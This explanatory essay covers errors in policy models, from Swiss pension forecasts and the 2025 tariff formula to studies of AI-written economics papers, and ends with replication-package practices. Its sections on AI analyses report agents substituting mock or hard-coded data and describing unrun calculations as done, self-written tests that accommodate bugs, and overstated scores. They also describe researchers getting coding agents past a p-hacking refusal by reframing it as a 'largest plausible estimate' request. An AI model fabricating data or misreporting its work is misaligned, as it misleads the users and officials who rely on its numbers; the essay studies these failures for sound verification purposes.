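The Swiss government found the error in its own pension forecasts. The Federal Social Insurance Office (BSV) regularly projects the finances of the AHV, the state old-age pension. During internal checks in 2024, its staff noticed that projected long-term spending looked implausibly high and traced the problem to two formulas.

On August 6, 2024, the office announced that it had overestimated spending in 2033 by about 4 billion francs, or 6 percent. The Swiss Times' *AHV expenditure likely to be 6 percent lower according to new calculations* (2024) reports that the expected deficit for that year fell from over 7 billion francs to about 4 billion. Six weeks later, the office lowered its estimate of the error to 2.5 billion francs, on spending of 69 billion, according to blue News' *Confederation expects 2.5 billion less AHV expenditure in 2033* (2024).

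In September 2022, Swiss voters had narrowly approved a higher retirement age for women, and in March 2024 they had approved a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year. *AHV glitch relieves the federal government, but could be expensive* (Fischer, 2024) reports that the state of the pension fund was an argument in both campaigns. The Greens and the women's section of the Social Democrats asked the courts to annul the 2022 vote, but the Federal Supreme Court unanimously refused.

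Between late June and late August, the office's staff built two alternative models rather than only repairing the two formulas, according to BSV's *Interne Modelle zur Projektion der Ausgaben der AHV* (2024). The figures in the August announcement were the average of the two models' results. Staff also ran the models on past years, for which they knew the true spending, and BSV's *Projektion der AHV-Ausgaben und der Umlageergebnisse* (2024) reports that the results were reliable. This is a good test for a forecast, but it is limited here because the old formulas went wrong mainly in the long run, and a model can match ten past years and still be wrong about later decades.

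The interior minister hired a law firm to investigate. Its report, published in December 2024, was milder than the office's own announcement. Töny (2024), in a chronicle of Swiss politics, writes that the firm found no actual errors in the formulas but concluded that the office had built them into the model without enough methodological depth. The firm also cleared the office of carelessness. A formula can be defensible on paper and still give absurd results when a program applies it year after year, and a reviewer who checks each formula separately would approve it.

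### The tariff formula of April 2025

The tariffs that President Trump announced on April 2, 2025 rested on a model short enough to print in full. The Office of the US Trade Representative gave this formula for each country:

tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

A tariff raises the price of imports by the tariff times φ, the pass-through. Buyers cut their purchases by ε percent for each 1 percent rise in price, so imports fall by ε × φ × tariff × imports. To close the whole trade deficit, that fall must equal imports minus exports, and solving for the tariff gives the formula. The administration set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the rate is the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10 percent.

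In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and exported about $144 billion. The $295 billion deficit is 67 percent of imports, and half of that rounds to 34 percent, the tariff rate Trump announced for China.

Two days after the announcement, the AEI economists proposed a pass-through of 0.945. The product of the parameters is then 4 × 0.945 = 3.78, so every rate is divided by that number before the minimum applies. China's rate falls from 34 percent to 9 percent, which the minimum raises to 10 percent. Vietnam's falls from 46 percent to about 12 percent.

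Even with the right parameter, the rates may be bad policy. The formula leaves out trade in services, and it assumes that the United States should have balanced trade with every country, a goal few economists share.

Within hours of the announcement, people noticed that several chatbots, when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits, proposed much the same calculation. Many concluded that an official had asked one, but nobody established this. Someone in a hurry would also think first of dividing the deficit by imports, so the resemblance is weak evidence. People can make an error like this without AI, and the check that caught it works equally well on a parameter that an AI assistant has picked.

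### Seven cases compared

Two older disputes also involved errors. In 2001 John Donohue and Steven Levitt argued that legal abortion had caused much of the fall in American crime in the 1990s. In 2005 Christopher Foote and Christopher Goetz, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, checked the code for one set of their tests. It left out controls, described in the text, for changes specific to each state and year. It also used the number of arrests where the argument called for arrests per person. Donohue and Levitt admitted the omission, and in their reply they again found an effect by using a better measure of abortion.

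The other dispute is about deworming in Kenya. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that treating children for intestinal worms improved attendance at their own schools and at schools several kilometers away. They gave their data and code to epidemiologists, who published a reanalysis in 2015. The code had missed some neighboring schools when it counted treated children nearby. Miguel and Kremer accepted the corrections but maintained that treatment did benefit other schools over shorter distances.

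| Case | Published result | After correction | Origin | How someone found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public debt and growth | −0.1% growth when debt is above 90% of GDP | 2.2% (critics); 1.0% or 2.0% (authors) | Excluded years and weights; smaller coding errors | Critics obtained the working spreadsheet | 3 years |
| Housing rules | GDP 3.7% higher with looser rules in three cities | 0.02% higher | Coding errors and a formula that depends on units | A critic ran the posted code | 4 years |
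| Climate damage | Income 19% lower by mid-century; output 62% lower by 2100 | 17% by mid-century (authors); 23% by 2100 (critics) | Wrong data for one country; understated uncertainty | Critics re-estimated the model and tested its dependence on one country | 16 months |
| Swiss pensions | 2033 spending of about 71.5 billion francs | 69 billion francs | Two formulas unsuited to the long run | Staff noticed implausible output | Nearly 2 years after the 2022 vote |
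| US tariffs | 34% on China, 46% on Vietnam | 10% and about 12% | Wrong parameter | Economists read the cited study | 2 days |
| Abortion and crime (Foote and Goetz on Donohue and Levitt) | Legal abortion lowered arrests of young people | Little or no effect in the corrected tests | Missing controls in the code; arrests not measured per person | Critics compared the code with the text | 4 years |
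| Deworming (reanalysis of Miguel and Kremer) | Attendance rose in treated schools and in others up to 6 km away | Gain in treated schools remained; effect on distant schools largely disappeared | Coding error in counting nearby schools | Reanalysts worked through the authors' data and code | 11 years |

Coding errors appear in four of the seven cases (debt, housing, abortion and deworming) but were the main problem in only two or three. In the deworming study, fixing the code alone removed one of the claims. In the housing paper, fixing the code reversed the headline number, but the formula turned out to be a larger problem. In the abortion study, the missing controls accounted for part of the change in the results and the choice of measure for the rest. The main problem was the choice of years and weights in the debt case, data in the climate case, a parameter in the tariff case and formulas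 in the Swiss pension case. The Swiss case would also count as a coding error if the term includes programming a sound formula incorrectly.

In five of the seven cases, critics worked with the original data or code, which the authors had posted or handed over. Critics could find the tariff error just by looking up a cited source. Spotting the Swiss error required knowing roughly what pension spending should look like, and Caplan checked the housing paper with arithmetic that needed only a calculator. Outsiders found the error in six cases, and several of them had argued for the opposite policy.

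These fractions are not estimates of how errors arise in general, because there are only seven cases and they were not chosen at random. Each case is included because the number was influential and someone found the error, so the table omits errors that nobody has found. It also omits errors that a referee or colleague caught before publication, which is why it makes referees look useless. Most of the discoveries required access to the files, so the table also overrepresents authors who shared theirs.

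Fame also distorts the mix of error origins. Anyone can understand that a formula stopped five rows too early, and its author can hardly deny it, but an argument over weights can't be settled as clearly. That is probably why the debt paper became known for the spreadsheet slip, even though the excluded years and the weights accounted for most of the error. All seven subjects also had opponents with the skill and motive to look for errors, while a county's estimate of what a new bus line will cost usually has no one with either.

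## How AI-built analyses go wrong

As far as anyone has shown, people built all seven of those models. Researchers have since begun to check analyses written by AI systems. Many of the mistakes are also common in human work, such as a wrong formula or a poor comparison group, but others are unusual there. For example, an AI assistant that can't open a data file may make up substitute data and carry on, or it may answer a vague question without mentioning that the question had several meanings. Error rates vary enormously between AI systems, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which system produced it.

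### A thousand papers from Zurich

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, produces economics papers without human guidance. It produced 1,000 between January and April 2026. Its founders hope that governments could one day use cheap automated studies to find out whether policies anywhere in the world have worked.

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* has more safeguards than an ordinary chat window, according to a description of the project. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, chooses a policy question, downloads real data from public sources, writes the analysis in the statistical language R and drafts the paper. If the data aren't available, it is supposed to change the question and never invent data. Eleven other models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and audit code, so that no model evaluates its own work. Each draft goes through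 advisor checks, separate reviews of its theory, exhibits and prose, referee reports and a revision. The system also scans the code for fabricated data and tests whether the results replicate. Papers that fail these checks lose ground in a tournament against articles from leading journals.

The founders still didn't know how good the papers were, because hiring skilled reviewers for all of them would have cost too much. So Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an AI verifier scan all 1,000. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to a passage from *The Economist* that Cowen quotes.

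Some of the severe errors invalidate a paper's headline result, which implies that others do less damage, so 842 is probably higher than the number of papers with a consequential error. A model flagged these cases and no person has checked them all, so some will be false alarms. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that verifiers detect a smaller share of the errors when a paper contains more than one, so the scan may also have missed some.

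People often compare the 842 with the result of another review, which found a grave error in one in ten papers at top journals. *The Economist* cautions that the two reviews are not directly comparable. The journal articles had already passed referees and editors, while only AI reviewers had checked the APE papers.

The error rate is hard to guess from the papers themselves. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compared 912 of these AI papers with 41 articles from two leading economics journals. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored the execution of each paper from 1 to 5. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84, with no significant difference in the quality of their robustness checks. Other models rated the quality of each paper's ideas from a one-paragraph summary, and the gap there was much larger. Li attributes 71 percent of the overall difference to ideas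 and 29 percent to execution.

The execution gap is modest even though 84 percent of the papers have severe errors, probably because the model scored the text without looking at the code. APE papers have the robustness tables and careful prose of a published article. These used to be some evidence of care, because they took a person months to produce. An AI system produces them in every paper, including one whose code merged two files incorrectly.

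The papers also use similar methods. Li found that 74 percent of them rely mainly on difference-in-differences, compared with 24 percent of the human articles. This method suits the policy changes the pipeline looks for, which affected some places and not others. But if the model tends to choose comparison groups badly, the same error could recur in hundreds of papers, while a human economist's errors mostly stay in that economist's own work. *HLER* (2026), which proposes keeping people in the loop, also links APE's full automation to hypotheses that the model made up and too little checking of whether a study is feasible.

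Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed a different set of 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, also 84 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the nine agents they tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The matching percentages are a coincidence, since integrity defects are not the same as severe errors.

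The Zurich scan covers only papers from the first four months of 2026. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Papers from those models may well contain fewer errors, but the scan can't show how many fewer.

### Code that does not do what the paper describes

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked individual results instead of whole papers. They collected 144 AI-written papers that came with code. A coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed every reported result and read the code to see whether it could have produced that result. If reading didn't settle the question, the agent ran the code. The papers are about AI research, not economics, but the method would work on any paper whose numbers come from a program.

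The agent verified half of the 6,978 results. It could not verify another 29 percent, usually because the code was missing or incomplete. The remaining 21 percent contradicted the code or its output. Chen and colleagues call these contradictions fabrications, but their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. It includes metrics with a mistake in the formula, so the category overlaps heavily with coding errors. Human experts reviewed 144 of the flagged results and confirmed 142. Nobody measured how many contradictions the agent overlooked.

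Most of the contradictions (1,174 of 1,479) concerned the experimental procedure. In 45 percent of those, the code contained a simulated or typed-in value where the paper described a real calculation. Another 99 contradictions involved wrong data, and about two-thirds of those used mock data instead of the real data the paper named. Together, these substitutions account for roughly 590 contradictions, or two-fifths of the total. In one conference paper, a claimed improvement on real datasets rested on a list of scores written directly into the script, and a comment in the code mentioned "creating synthetic data" for demonstration.

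The study of 110 human-written papers found duplicated rows and mislabeled variables, but it had no category for invented data. Some researchers do commit fraud, but they know the results they enter are false and may lose their careers over it. An AI system can enter a false result to get a program to run, then describe the planned calculation as if it had happened. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems take these shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement.

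In a policy analysis, the data would be the weak point. Suppose an AI assistant can't download a state's file of school test scores, so it generates plausible scores to test its code and never replaces them. The report still describes the state file, and the regression table looks normal. If the program generates the same random numbers each time, a rerun will also give the same result.

The table shows how much the problem varied by source. Three of the four sources are automated research systems, and the fourth is Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that accepted papers with an AI as the main author.

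| Source | Year | Models | Papers checked | Papers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek Coder | 30 | 43% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | Not given | 27 | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | Not given | 27 | 81% |
| FARS | 2026 | Not given | 30 | 10% |

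Only 0.4 percent of individual results from FARS, the newest system, contradicted the code, a far lower share than for the other systems. Chen and colleagues credit more advanced models and a more elaborate division of work among agents. Invented values may therefore become rare in well-designed systems, although the conference papers had problems even with people involved. A low rate also means only that a paper matches its code. The analysis can still be flawed, as it was with the tariff formula, which matched its description perfectly.

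Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI systems reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. According to the same passage in Cowen, when the results differed, the original paper was at fault about as often as the AI, and its share of the faults was larger with better models.

AI assistants often report that they have tested their code, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same model wrote the code and the tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers engineering programs, sorts the ways such tests fail into six categories. Some tests cover too few situations, make only generic consistency checks, or contain assertions that don't really test anything. Others rely on the code they are meant to check, or accommodate its mistakes. Sometimes the model changes the program after testing it and doesn't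 test it again. As an example of a generic consistency check, a test that broadband coverage lies between 0 and 100 percent would pass whether the code put the subsidy's effect at 17 points or 49.

### Correct answers with something missing

A model can also leave out part of the answer. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests for this with 70 requests about real or realistic spreadsheets. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the requests the way they would ask a colleague, and experts listed what a good answer must contain. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

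In September 2026 the best of 20 systems, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3 percent, and the median was 19.3 percent. These scores don't measure how often AI fails at everyday spreadsheet work, because each professional started from a task that AI models had already got wrong. An attempt also has to meet every criterion on a list that averages 11, and a system that met each of 11 unrelated criteria 92 percent of the time would pass only 40 percent of attempts. Scores are rising quickly, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

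One request, about the rents on a set of properties, was for the tenancies with "discounts ending or actionable breaks", a break being a tenant's right to end the lease early. Nine tenancies qualified. Muse Spark 1.3 found the six with discounts about to end and gave the correct estimated rent for each, but it left out the three that qualified only because of a break. Those three were on a separate worksheet, where a filter hid one of them.

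Everything in that answer was right. Its precision (the share of listed items that belong) was six out of six, but its recall (the share of qualifying items listed) was six out of nine. Someone who checked the answer row by row against the workbook would have found no mistake. To notice the three missing tenancies, they would have had to know how many to expect or search the workbook themselves. If the nine rents were about equal, a landlord who added up only the listed ones would get a total about a third too low.

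OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a similar omission with a medical form. It found only three of the eight codes for patients who rarely leave home, though it gave the right values for those three. In another workbook, it recommended two products as ready and said that the file didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another worksheet had that information and showed that only one of the products was cleared. Wrongly saying that information is missing is worse than leaving it out, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

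People also leave things out. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula left out data, but their critics could point to the spreadsheet cell that contained the mistake. A finished list in a chat window has no such cell where a reader could see that something is missing. AI reviewers seem to have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Seven of the errors were found by none of the systems, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information from the paper.

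This kind of error can occur in many parts of a policy model. An assistant estimating the cost of a more generous tax credit might include the households that claim it now but leave out those that would start claiming it. An assistant adding up a city's spending on homelessness could miss the part in the police budget. In both cases, the total would be too low even though every figure in the table had a genuine source.

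### What an unclear question leaves to the assistant

Garre and colleagues point out that the short requests in that test assume context the asker shares with the reader, such as which worksheet is out of date or what "ready" means in that company. A colleague would know or would ask. The systems could not ask anyone during the test, so they had to choose an interpretation. An assistant in a chat can ask, but it can also choose an interpretation without asking.

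Suppose a city spends $1.2 million a year on free bus passes for teenagers, and a councillor asks an assistant what the program costs per rider. The city has issued 12,000 passes. In a typical month 8,000 teenagers use one, and 2,000 of them didn't take the bus before. The cost is $100 per pass holder, $150 per user and $600 per new rider.

All three figures correctly answer some version of the question. The first would suit a supporter of the program, and the last would suit an opponent. If the assistant replies that the program costs $150 per rider, the user can't tell from the reply whether it considered the other two figures. The choice does appear in the code, perhaps as a line that counts passes used in the past month, but a non-expert user won't read that line, and an expert who reads it will find no bug.

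An economist faces the same ambiguity but usually settles it by talking to the person who asked, or by knowing what the number is for. The failure is more dangerous for a non-expert user, who may not know that "rider" needs a definition. Better code doesn't solve this problem. A stronger model is more likely to compute the $150 correctly and perhaps more likely to mention the alternatives, but those are different skills.

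Even a clear question leaves many decisions open, such as which years to use and how to handle missing records. Two runs of the same agent can make these decisions differently, so a user who asks once sees only one of the possible answers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, about half of such pairs of runs gave statistically different estimates for the same table cell.

AI systems also make different analytical choices than people do. The finance professor Albert Menkveld took part in a project in which many research teams independently analyzed the same market data. Menkveld (2026) compared their estimates with those of AI systems and found that the two groups differ at a few key decisions. Some of the human estimates were absurd, with changes below −100,000 percent, but none of the AI estimates were like that. Menkveld suggests that one could call this a "benevolent type of AI error",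 since it removes a bias from the results.

An absurd figure is the easiest kind of error to notice. The Swiss pension office caught its faulty formulas because they produced one. If an AI system's questionable choices mostly produce reasonable-looking numbers, someone checking a single headline number will have less reason to question it.

### Whether assistants look for the result a user wants

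An assistant may also choose among these options to please the user. Economists call it p-hacking when someone tries many versions of an analysis and reports one because it is statistically significant. Political views can have a similar effect without deliberate cheating. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined 71 research teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration weakens public support for social programs. Teams that favored immigration tended to report more favorable effects than teams that opposed it.

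In early 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall and colleagues tested whether coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI would p-hack. They gave the agents data from published studies that had found little or no effect, and in some runs pressed them for a significant result. The agents mostly returned estimates close to the published ones. When the researchers asked them outright to p-hack, the agents refused, and some said it would be misconduct.

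The researchers got around this by asking instead for the largest plausible estimate and presenting the request as a responsible way to report uncertainty. The agents then ran many versions of the analysis and selected the biggest effect, which in some cases was about three times the published one. Studies that left the analyst more choices were easier to manipulate.

The first result is reassuring about users who openly ask for a dishonest answer, but few people ask for one. The second is more relevant to policy debates, because "What is the most this could save?" is an ordinary question from a politician's office. An honest reply would give the top of a range and say that it is the top, but the politician may later quote the figure in a speech without the words "at most".

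In early 2026, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu had AI analysts test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, varying both the model and the persona described in the prompt. The analysts often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the persona shifted the balance of conclusions, even among analyses that an AI auditor had judged sound. This suggests that users with strong political views might tilt the result by describing those views or by calling a subsidy "wasteful" in the question, though the experiment didn't test party politics.

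Some AI systems favor good results even when no user asks for them. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited five systems that write research papers and confirmed 22 errors in their reported scores. In 13 cases, a rerun gave a different score. Nine of those 13 reruns came within 5 percent of the reported score, and random variation between runs could explain gaps of that size. But the reported score was better than the rerun in all nine cases. If each gap had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. One system, the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist, also picked favorable results from different stages of its search. ScientistOne, the system the paper introduces, had no confirmed errors of this kind.

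The best evidence on the other side comes from a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that raters who didn't know which papers came from agents scored the agents' papers higher than recent human preprints for rigor and measured claims, but lower for novelty.

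Most of those agents' studies were experiments on small language models, so another agent could test a doubtful claim by running the experiment again. A policy analyst can't do the same with, say, the years when a county went without its bus subsidy.

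## What to ask for along with the number

A councillor who hears that free bus passes cost $150 per rider can't check that figure by looking at it. Someone has to open the files behind it to learn what "rider" means or whether the spending data are real. Economics journals had the same problem with the papers they received, and many of the leading ones now ask for a replication package before they accept a paper. They wrote their rules for professional economists, but most of what they ask for also suits a model that an AI assistant built in an afternoon.

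### What the journals require

The American Economic Association, which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other leading journals, introduced its rules on data and code in 2005 and has replaced them four times. The current version, the *Data and Code Availability Policy*, requires authors to deposit their files in a public archive before their paper is accepted.

The deposit must include the raw data files as the authors first obtained them, unless the data are confidential or a trusted archive already holds the exact extract. Authors must also include every program that turns the raw data into the file they analyzed, even if they can't share the raw data. A written statement gives the source of each dataset and the time and money an outsider would need to get it.

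A document called the README lists the package's contents, the software versions and the expected running time, gives the steps in order, and matches each program to the table or figure it produces. The AEA encourages authors to use a shared template from the Social Science Data Editors, who check packages at different journals. They based it on more than 2,500 packages they had reviewed. According to their *template README*, a good package runs from a few automated scripts, with no manual steps unless they are unavoidable. In the sample text in the Review of Economic Studies' *Template README and Guidance*, the program "05_table5" makes Table 5, so a reader who doubts that table knows which file to open.

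The American Economic Association does not accept a Dropbox folder or a personal website as an archive. The owner can change or delete files there at any time, so a critic could end up checking different files from the ones the authors used.

### How a data editor checks a package

The AEA appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, in 2018. His team checks whether the data and software are available and whether the code is complete and clear. It then runs the code, as far as time and computing power allow, and compares the results with those in the article.

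Each check produces a report for the authors that separates required changes from suggested ones. The AEA Data Editor's *impacts of aea data editing* counts 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, and most papers go through no more than two rounds. If the authors have to change the manuscript, the AEA Data Editor tells them to describe the changes in a letter to both editors, including any effect on key estimates. A failed check usually means another round of work for the authors, but a changed headline number goes back to an editor who has accepted the paper only conditionally.

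Undergraduates do almost all of this checking, after about 20 hours of training. They don't need to know much economics to find a missing file, a program that stops halfway or a table that doesn't match the output. Their job doesn't include judging whether a comparison group is fair. Non-expert users could learn to do some of the same work.

### Whether the rules work

As packages became common after 2014, journals that hired a data editor made much of their gain within a year. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* also compares journals with and without a data editor in 2023.

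| Share of sampled articles with | Journals with a data editor | Journals without one |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a package | 96% | 77% |
| Analysis code | 93% | 77% |
| Cleaning code | 82% | 57% |
| Raw data | 42% | 23% |
| The final data file | 37% | 53% |

The last row need not indicate a failure, since anyone with the raw data and the cleaning code can make the final file. Only three journals had no data editor, and they may differ from the others in other ways, so the improvement within journals is better evidence. But a journal may tighten its rules around the time it hires someone to enforce them, as the AEA did, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

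A rule that nobody enforces seems to achieve little. The *Journal of Development Economics* had a mandatory policy in 2022, yet most of the articles Brodeur looked at had no package. When he wrote to the authors, some said they hadn't known about the policy. A few had sent their files to the journal and were surprised that it hadn't posted them.

Raw data remain the weak point, even at journals with a data editor. Most of the packages in the Institute for Replication's sample lacked the raw data, the cleaning code or both. Nineteen percent of the institute's teams said missing raw data kept them from doing some robustness checks, and 18 percent said it kept them from redefining key variables. More than half of the teams skipped the question, so these figures are rough.

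A hidden mistake in data cleaning can also favor one side of a debate. If an analyst studying a job-training program deletes everyone with no recorded income, most of the people who are still unemployed are dropped from the data, and the program looks more effective than it was.

### Why the package should record software versions

For one of the 110 papers in the institute's sample, about half of the main claims failed when checkers ran the original code and data in a different version of the statistical language R. The effects either lost their statistical significance or changed direction. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this to a default for generating random numbers that R's developers changed in version 3.6.0, released in 2019.

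A computer takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, and a setting called the seed determines where in the sequence the program starts. Authors record the seed so that others will get the same numbers. Many programs use R's sample() function to pick items at random, such as 500 households from a list of 10,000. When the list was very long, the old version of that function was more likely to pick some items than others, a flaw that Kellie Ottoboni and Philip Stark documented, according to R / Notes' *Remember the change in the sample() function of R 3.6.0* (2019). The developers replaced the method in R 3.6.0, so the same seed now picks different households. *Change in normal random numbers between R 3.5.3 and R 3.6.0* (Martin, 2019) explains that other random numbers drawn afterwards can change too.

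The new method is better than the old one, and the original code didn't necessarily contain an error. But half of the paper's claims depended on which random numbers the program drew, so those claims are weak in any version. A checker who knows the original version can restore the old method with one line of code, recover the published numbers and then try other seeds. Without knowing the version, the checker can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the random number method, a changed data file or a misreported result. If the model averages many random simulations, running a hundred times as many would cut the random part of the average to about a tenth.

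This was the only paper in the sample whose results changed substantially with the software version, so the problem is probably rare. But recording the version takes only a minute, and smaller differences can come from unexpected places. The AEA Data Editor's *Finalize README* tells authors who use the program Stata to record how many processor cores their edition uses, because the number can affect how the program behaves.

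### The list for an AI-built model

An AI assistant can write most of a replication package. For example, *replication package*, by pedrohcgs, provides ready-made instructions for an assistant to assemble one to the AEA's standard. Following them doesn't verify the numbers, which takes a separate audit step.

It is best to ask for the package in the first message. ZBW's *The README File* (2026) advises researchers to start their documentation on the first day, because reconstructing it later is slow. If the user waits until the end to ask where a figure came from, the assistant may also give a plausible source instead of the one it used.

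| Item | Errors it can expose | What a non-expert can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and all later instructions | A vague or loaded question; repeated attempts to get a better answer | Read all of it |
| A specification written before the code | Code that computes something else; a word such as "rider" that nobody defined | Check the definitions against the question, and leave the code to a programmer or a second AI system |
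| The source and date of every dataset | A wrong, outdated or nonexistent source | Open each link and compare the dates and places covered |
| The raw data | Invented data; records lost or duplicated during cleaning | Look up some entries at the source and compare the number of rows |
| One script that runs everything | Manual steps that nobody saved | Ask someone to run it in an empty folder |
| Software versions and the random seed | Results that depend on the version or on the luck of the draw | Check that the list exists |
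| Every assumption, with its source | A wrong parameter; a figure used for something it doesn't measure | Find the figure in the source, and ask an expert whether it suits the model |
| A map from each quoted number to the line of code that produced it | A number that no program produced; a sentence that misdescribes a number | Compare the sentence with the description of the calculation |

Journals don't usually ask economists for the first item. The closest rule is the American Economic Association's requirement that authors include the original instructions for experiments, since wording can affect how people behave. Wording can affect an AI assistant too. The coding agents that refused to p-hack did search for the biggest effect when researchers asked for the largest plausible estimate, and a reader could spot that from the request without opening the code. The record does little to stop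 users who want to hide something, because they can ask the same question in five separate chats and hand over only the fifth.

For the bus passes, the specification could be one sentence: "Cost per rider is the city's yearly spending on the passes divided by the number of teenagers who use one in a typical month." The councillor can see that the figure includes teenagers who already took the bus. The assistant has to write this sentence before the code. If it summarizes finished code instead, any mistake in the code will become part of the specification, and comparing the two will no longer reveal it.

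#### Checking the data

Opening the data takes less skill than people may expect. The blog post *Trust, but Clone the Repo* describes a study of news coverage with a stated period of January 1990 to November 2025. The posted file began in July 2011, ended in January 2025 and had nothing from 2017 to 2020. A third of its 61 articles came from 2023, which made it hard to tell whether coverage had changed or recent articles were just easier to find. The same blogger checked a second paper's European region codes against the official list and found that 4 of 11 had the wrong names. The paper labeled Budapest as another region and described it as poorly educated, although its own table gave Budapest the highest share of graduates.

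Small datasets need a source as well. Training material from the Labor Dynamics Institute, whose lab does the AEA's checks, applies this even to the GDP deflator, a standard series for removing inflation. The date the data were downloaded matters because statistical agencies revise their figures, so the same link may lead to different numbers a year later.

To find invented data, a user can pick rows at random and look them up on the agency's own website. If the assistant made up the whole file, the first few rows will almost certainly be wrong. If it filled in only some of the rows, the user will need to check more of them. Suppose a tenth of the rows are false. The chance of catching at least one is then:

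- with 5 rows, 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent
- with 30 rows, 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent

Thirty lookups might take an hour, which is not much for a figure that a council is about to vote on.

Sometimes the assistant's own judgments become data, as when it labels each of 5,000 public comments as for or against a proposal. The package should then include the labels and the name and version of the language model. A company can withdraw a model, and a newer one may label some comments differently, but the saved labels would still let a checker reproduce the total and check a sample of the labels against the comments.

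#### From the assumption to the sentence

Each entry in the list of assumptions should state what the source measured as well as the value. In the case of the tariff formula, an entry reading "pass-through to import prices, 0.25" would have led readers to check the cited study, which gives a much higher figure for import prices. If the entry had given only the study's name and the number 0.25, it would have looked fine, because the study also covers retail prices.

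The map is the most useful item for someone who can't read code. The World Bank's *README Template for Reproducibility Packages* matches each table and figure to the script and line that made it. In a public debate, people quote sentences more often than tables, so the map should cover the sentences. Here is what it might look like for the bus passes.

| Sentence | Calculation | Location |
|---|---|---|
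| "The free pass costs the city $150 per rider." | $1.2 million ÷ 8,000 teenagers who used a pass in a typical month | cost.R, line 41 |
| "The program gets 12,000 teenagers onto the bus." | Passes issued | clean.R, line 18 |

The middle column alone shows that the second sentence is wrong. Some teenagers never use their pass, and most of those who do already took the bus. The number is correct, so no test of the code would have found the mistake.

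### When the data are confidential

Tax records, hospital files and many company datasets can't go into a public archive. For such data, the American Economic Association still requires the code, a public description of where the data came from and whom to contact, and a promise to keep the data for at least five years. It generally doesn't accept a promise to supply the data on request if the authors decide who gets them. The journal Economic Inquiry also asks for a replication package even if the data can't be in it.

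Authors can split their files into two archives, one with the code and public data and one with the confidential data. The American Economic Association suggests testing the split by unpacking both archives into an empty folder and checking whether anything is missing. If the data agreement allows it, authors can send the confidential archive to the data editor, who runs the code and then deletes the data.

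The Econometric Society's *Prepare and submit your replication package* lets authors with restricted data either help the checkers get temporary access or supply a synthetic dataset, which has the same layout as the real one but artificial values. With synthetic data, a checker can read the code and confirm that it runs, but can't confirm the headline number.

Synthetic data are riskier in an AI-built package because an assistant may also have used made-up values in the real analysis. The synthetic file should have its own folder and a name that identifies it as synthetic, and the main script should never read from it. A better check is to ask someone with access to the real data, such as an analyst at the agency that owns the records, to run the script and send back only the totals. Users should also find out whether they may show the data to an assistant, because uploading patient records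 to a company's server could break the agreement under which a hospital released them.

### A complete package can contain a wrong model

An assistant could supply every item on the list for the claim that the rural broadband fund raised coverage by 49 points. The specification would define the effect as the change in coverage in the subsidized areas, and the script would correctly produce 49. Only a reader who knows to look for a comparison group would notice that the definition lacks one.

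Checking the data at its source matters more than how polished the documents look. A polished README is no more a sign of care than polished prose, and it may be wrong about where the data came from.

Someone also has to use the files. The errors in Hsieh and Moretti's posted code went unreported for four years.

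## Rerunning and reading the code

Once the files arrive, a checker can rerun the code. A result that matches the headline number shows where that number came from, but checking whether it is right takes several more steps. Most need only arithmetic, and a few require reading the code.

### What a rerun proves

The checker should start in a folder that contains only the replication package. Otherwise the program may use a file left over from the assistant's session, or the checker may mistake an old table for a new one.

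Programs that worked for the assistant sometimes fail when rerun. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven AI models each write 21 small data projects, then ran every project in a clean environment. Of the 147 first versions, 107 ran from start to finish. Every project from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so, but only one of the 21 from GLM-5.3 Flash did.

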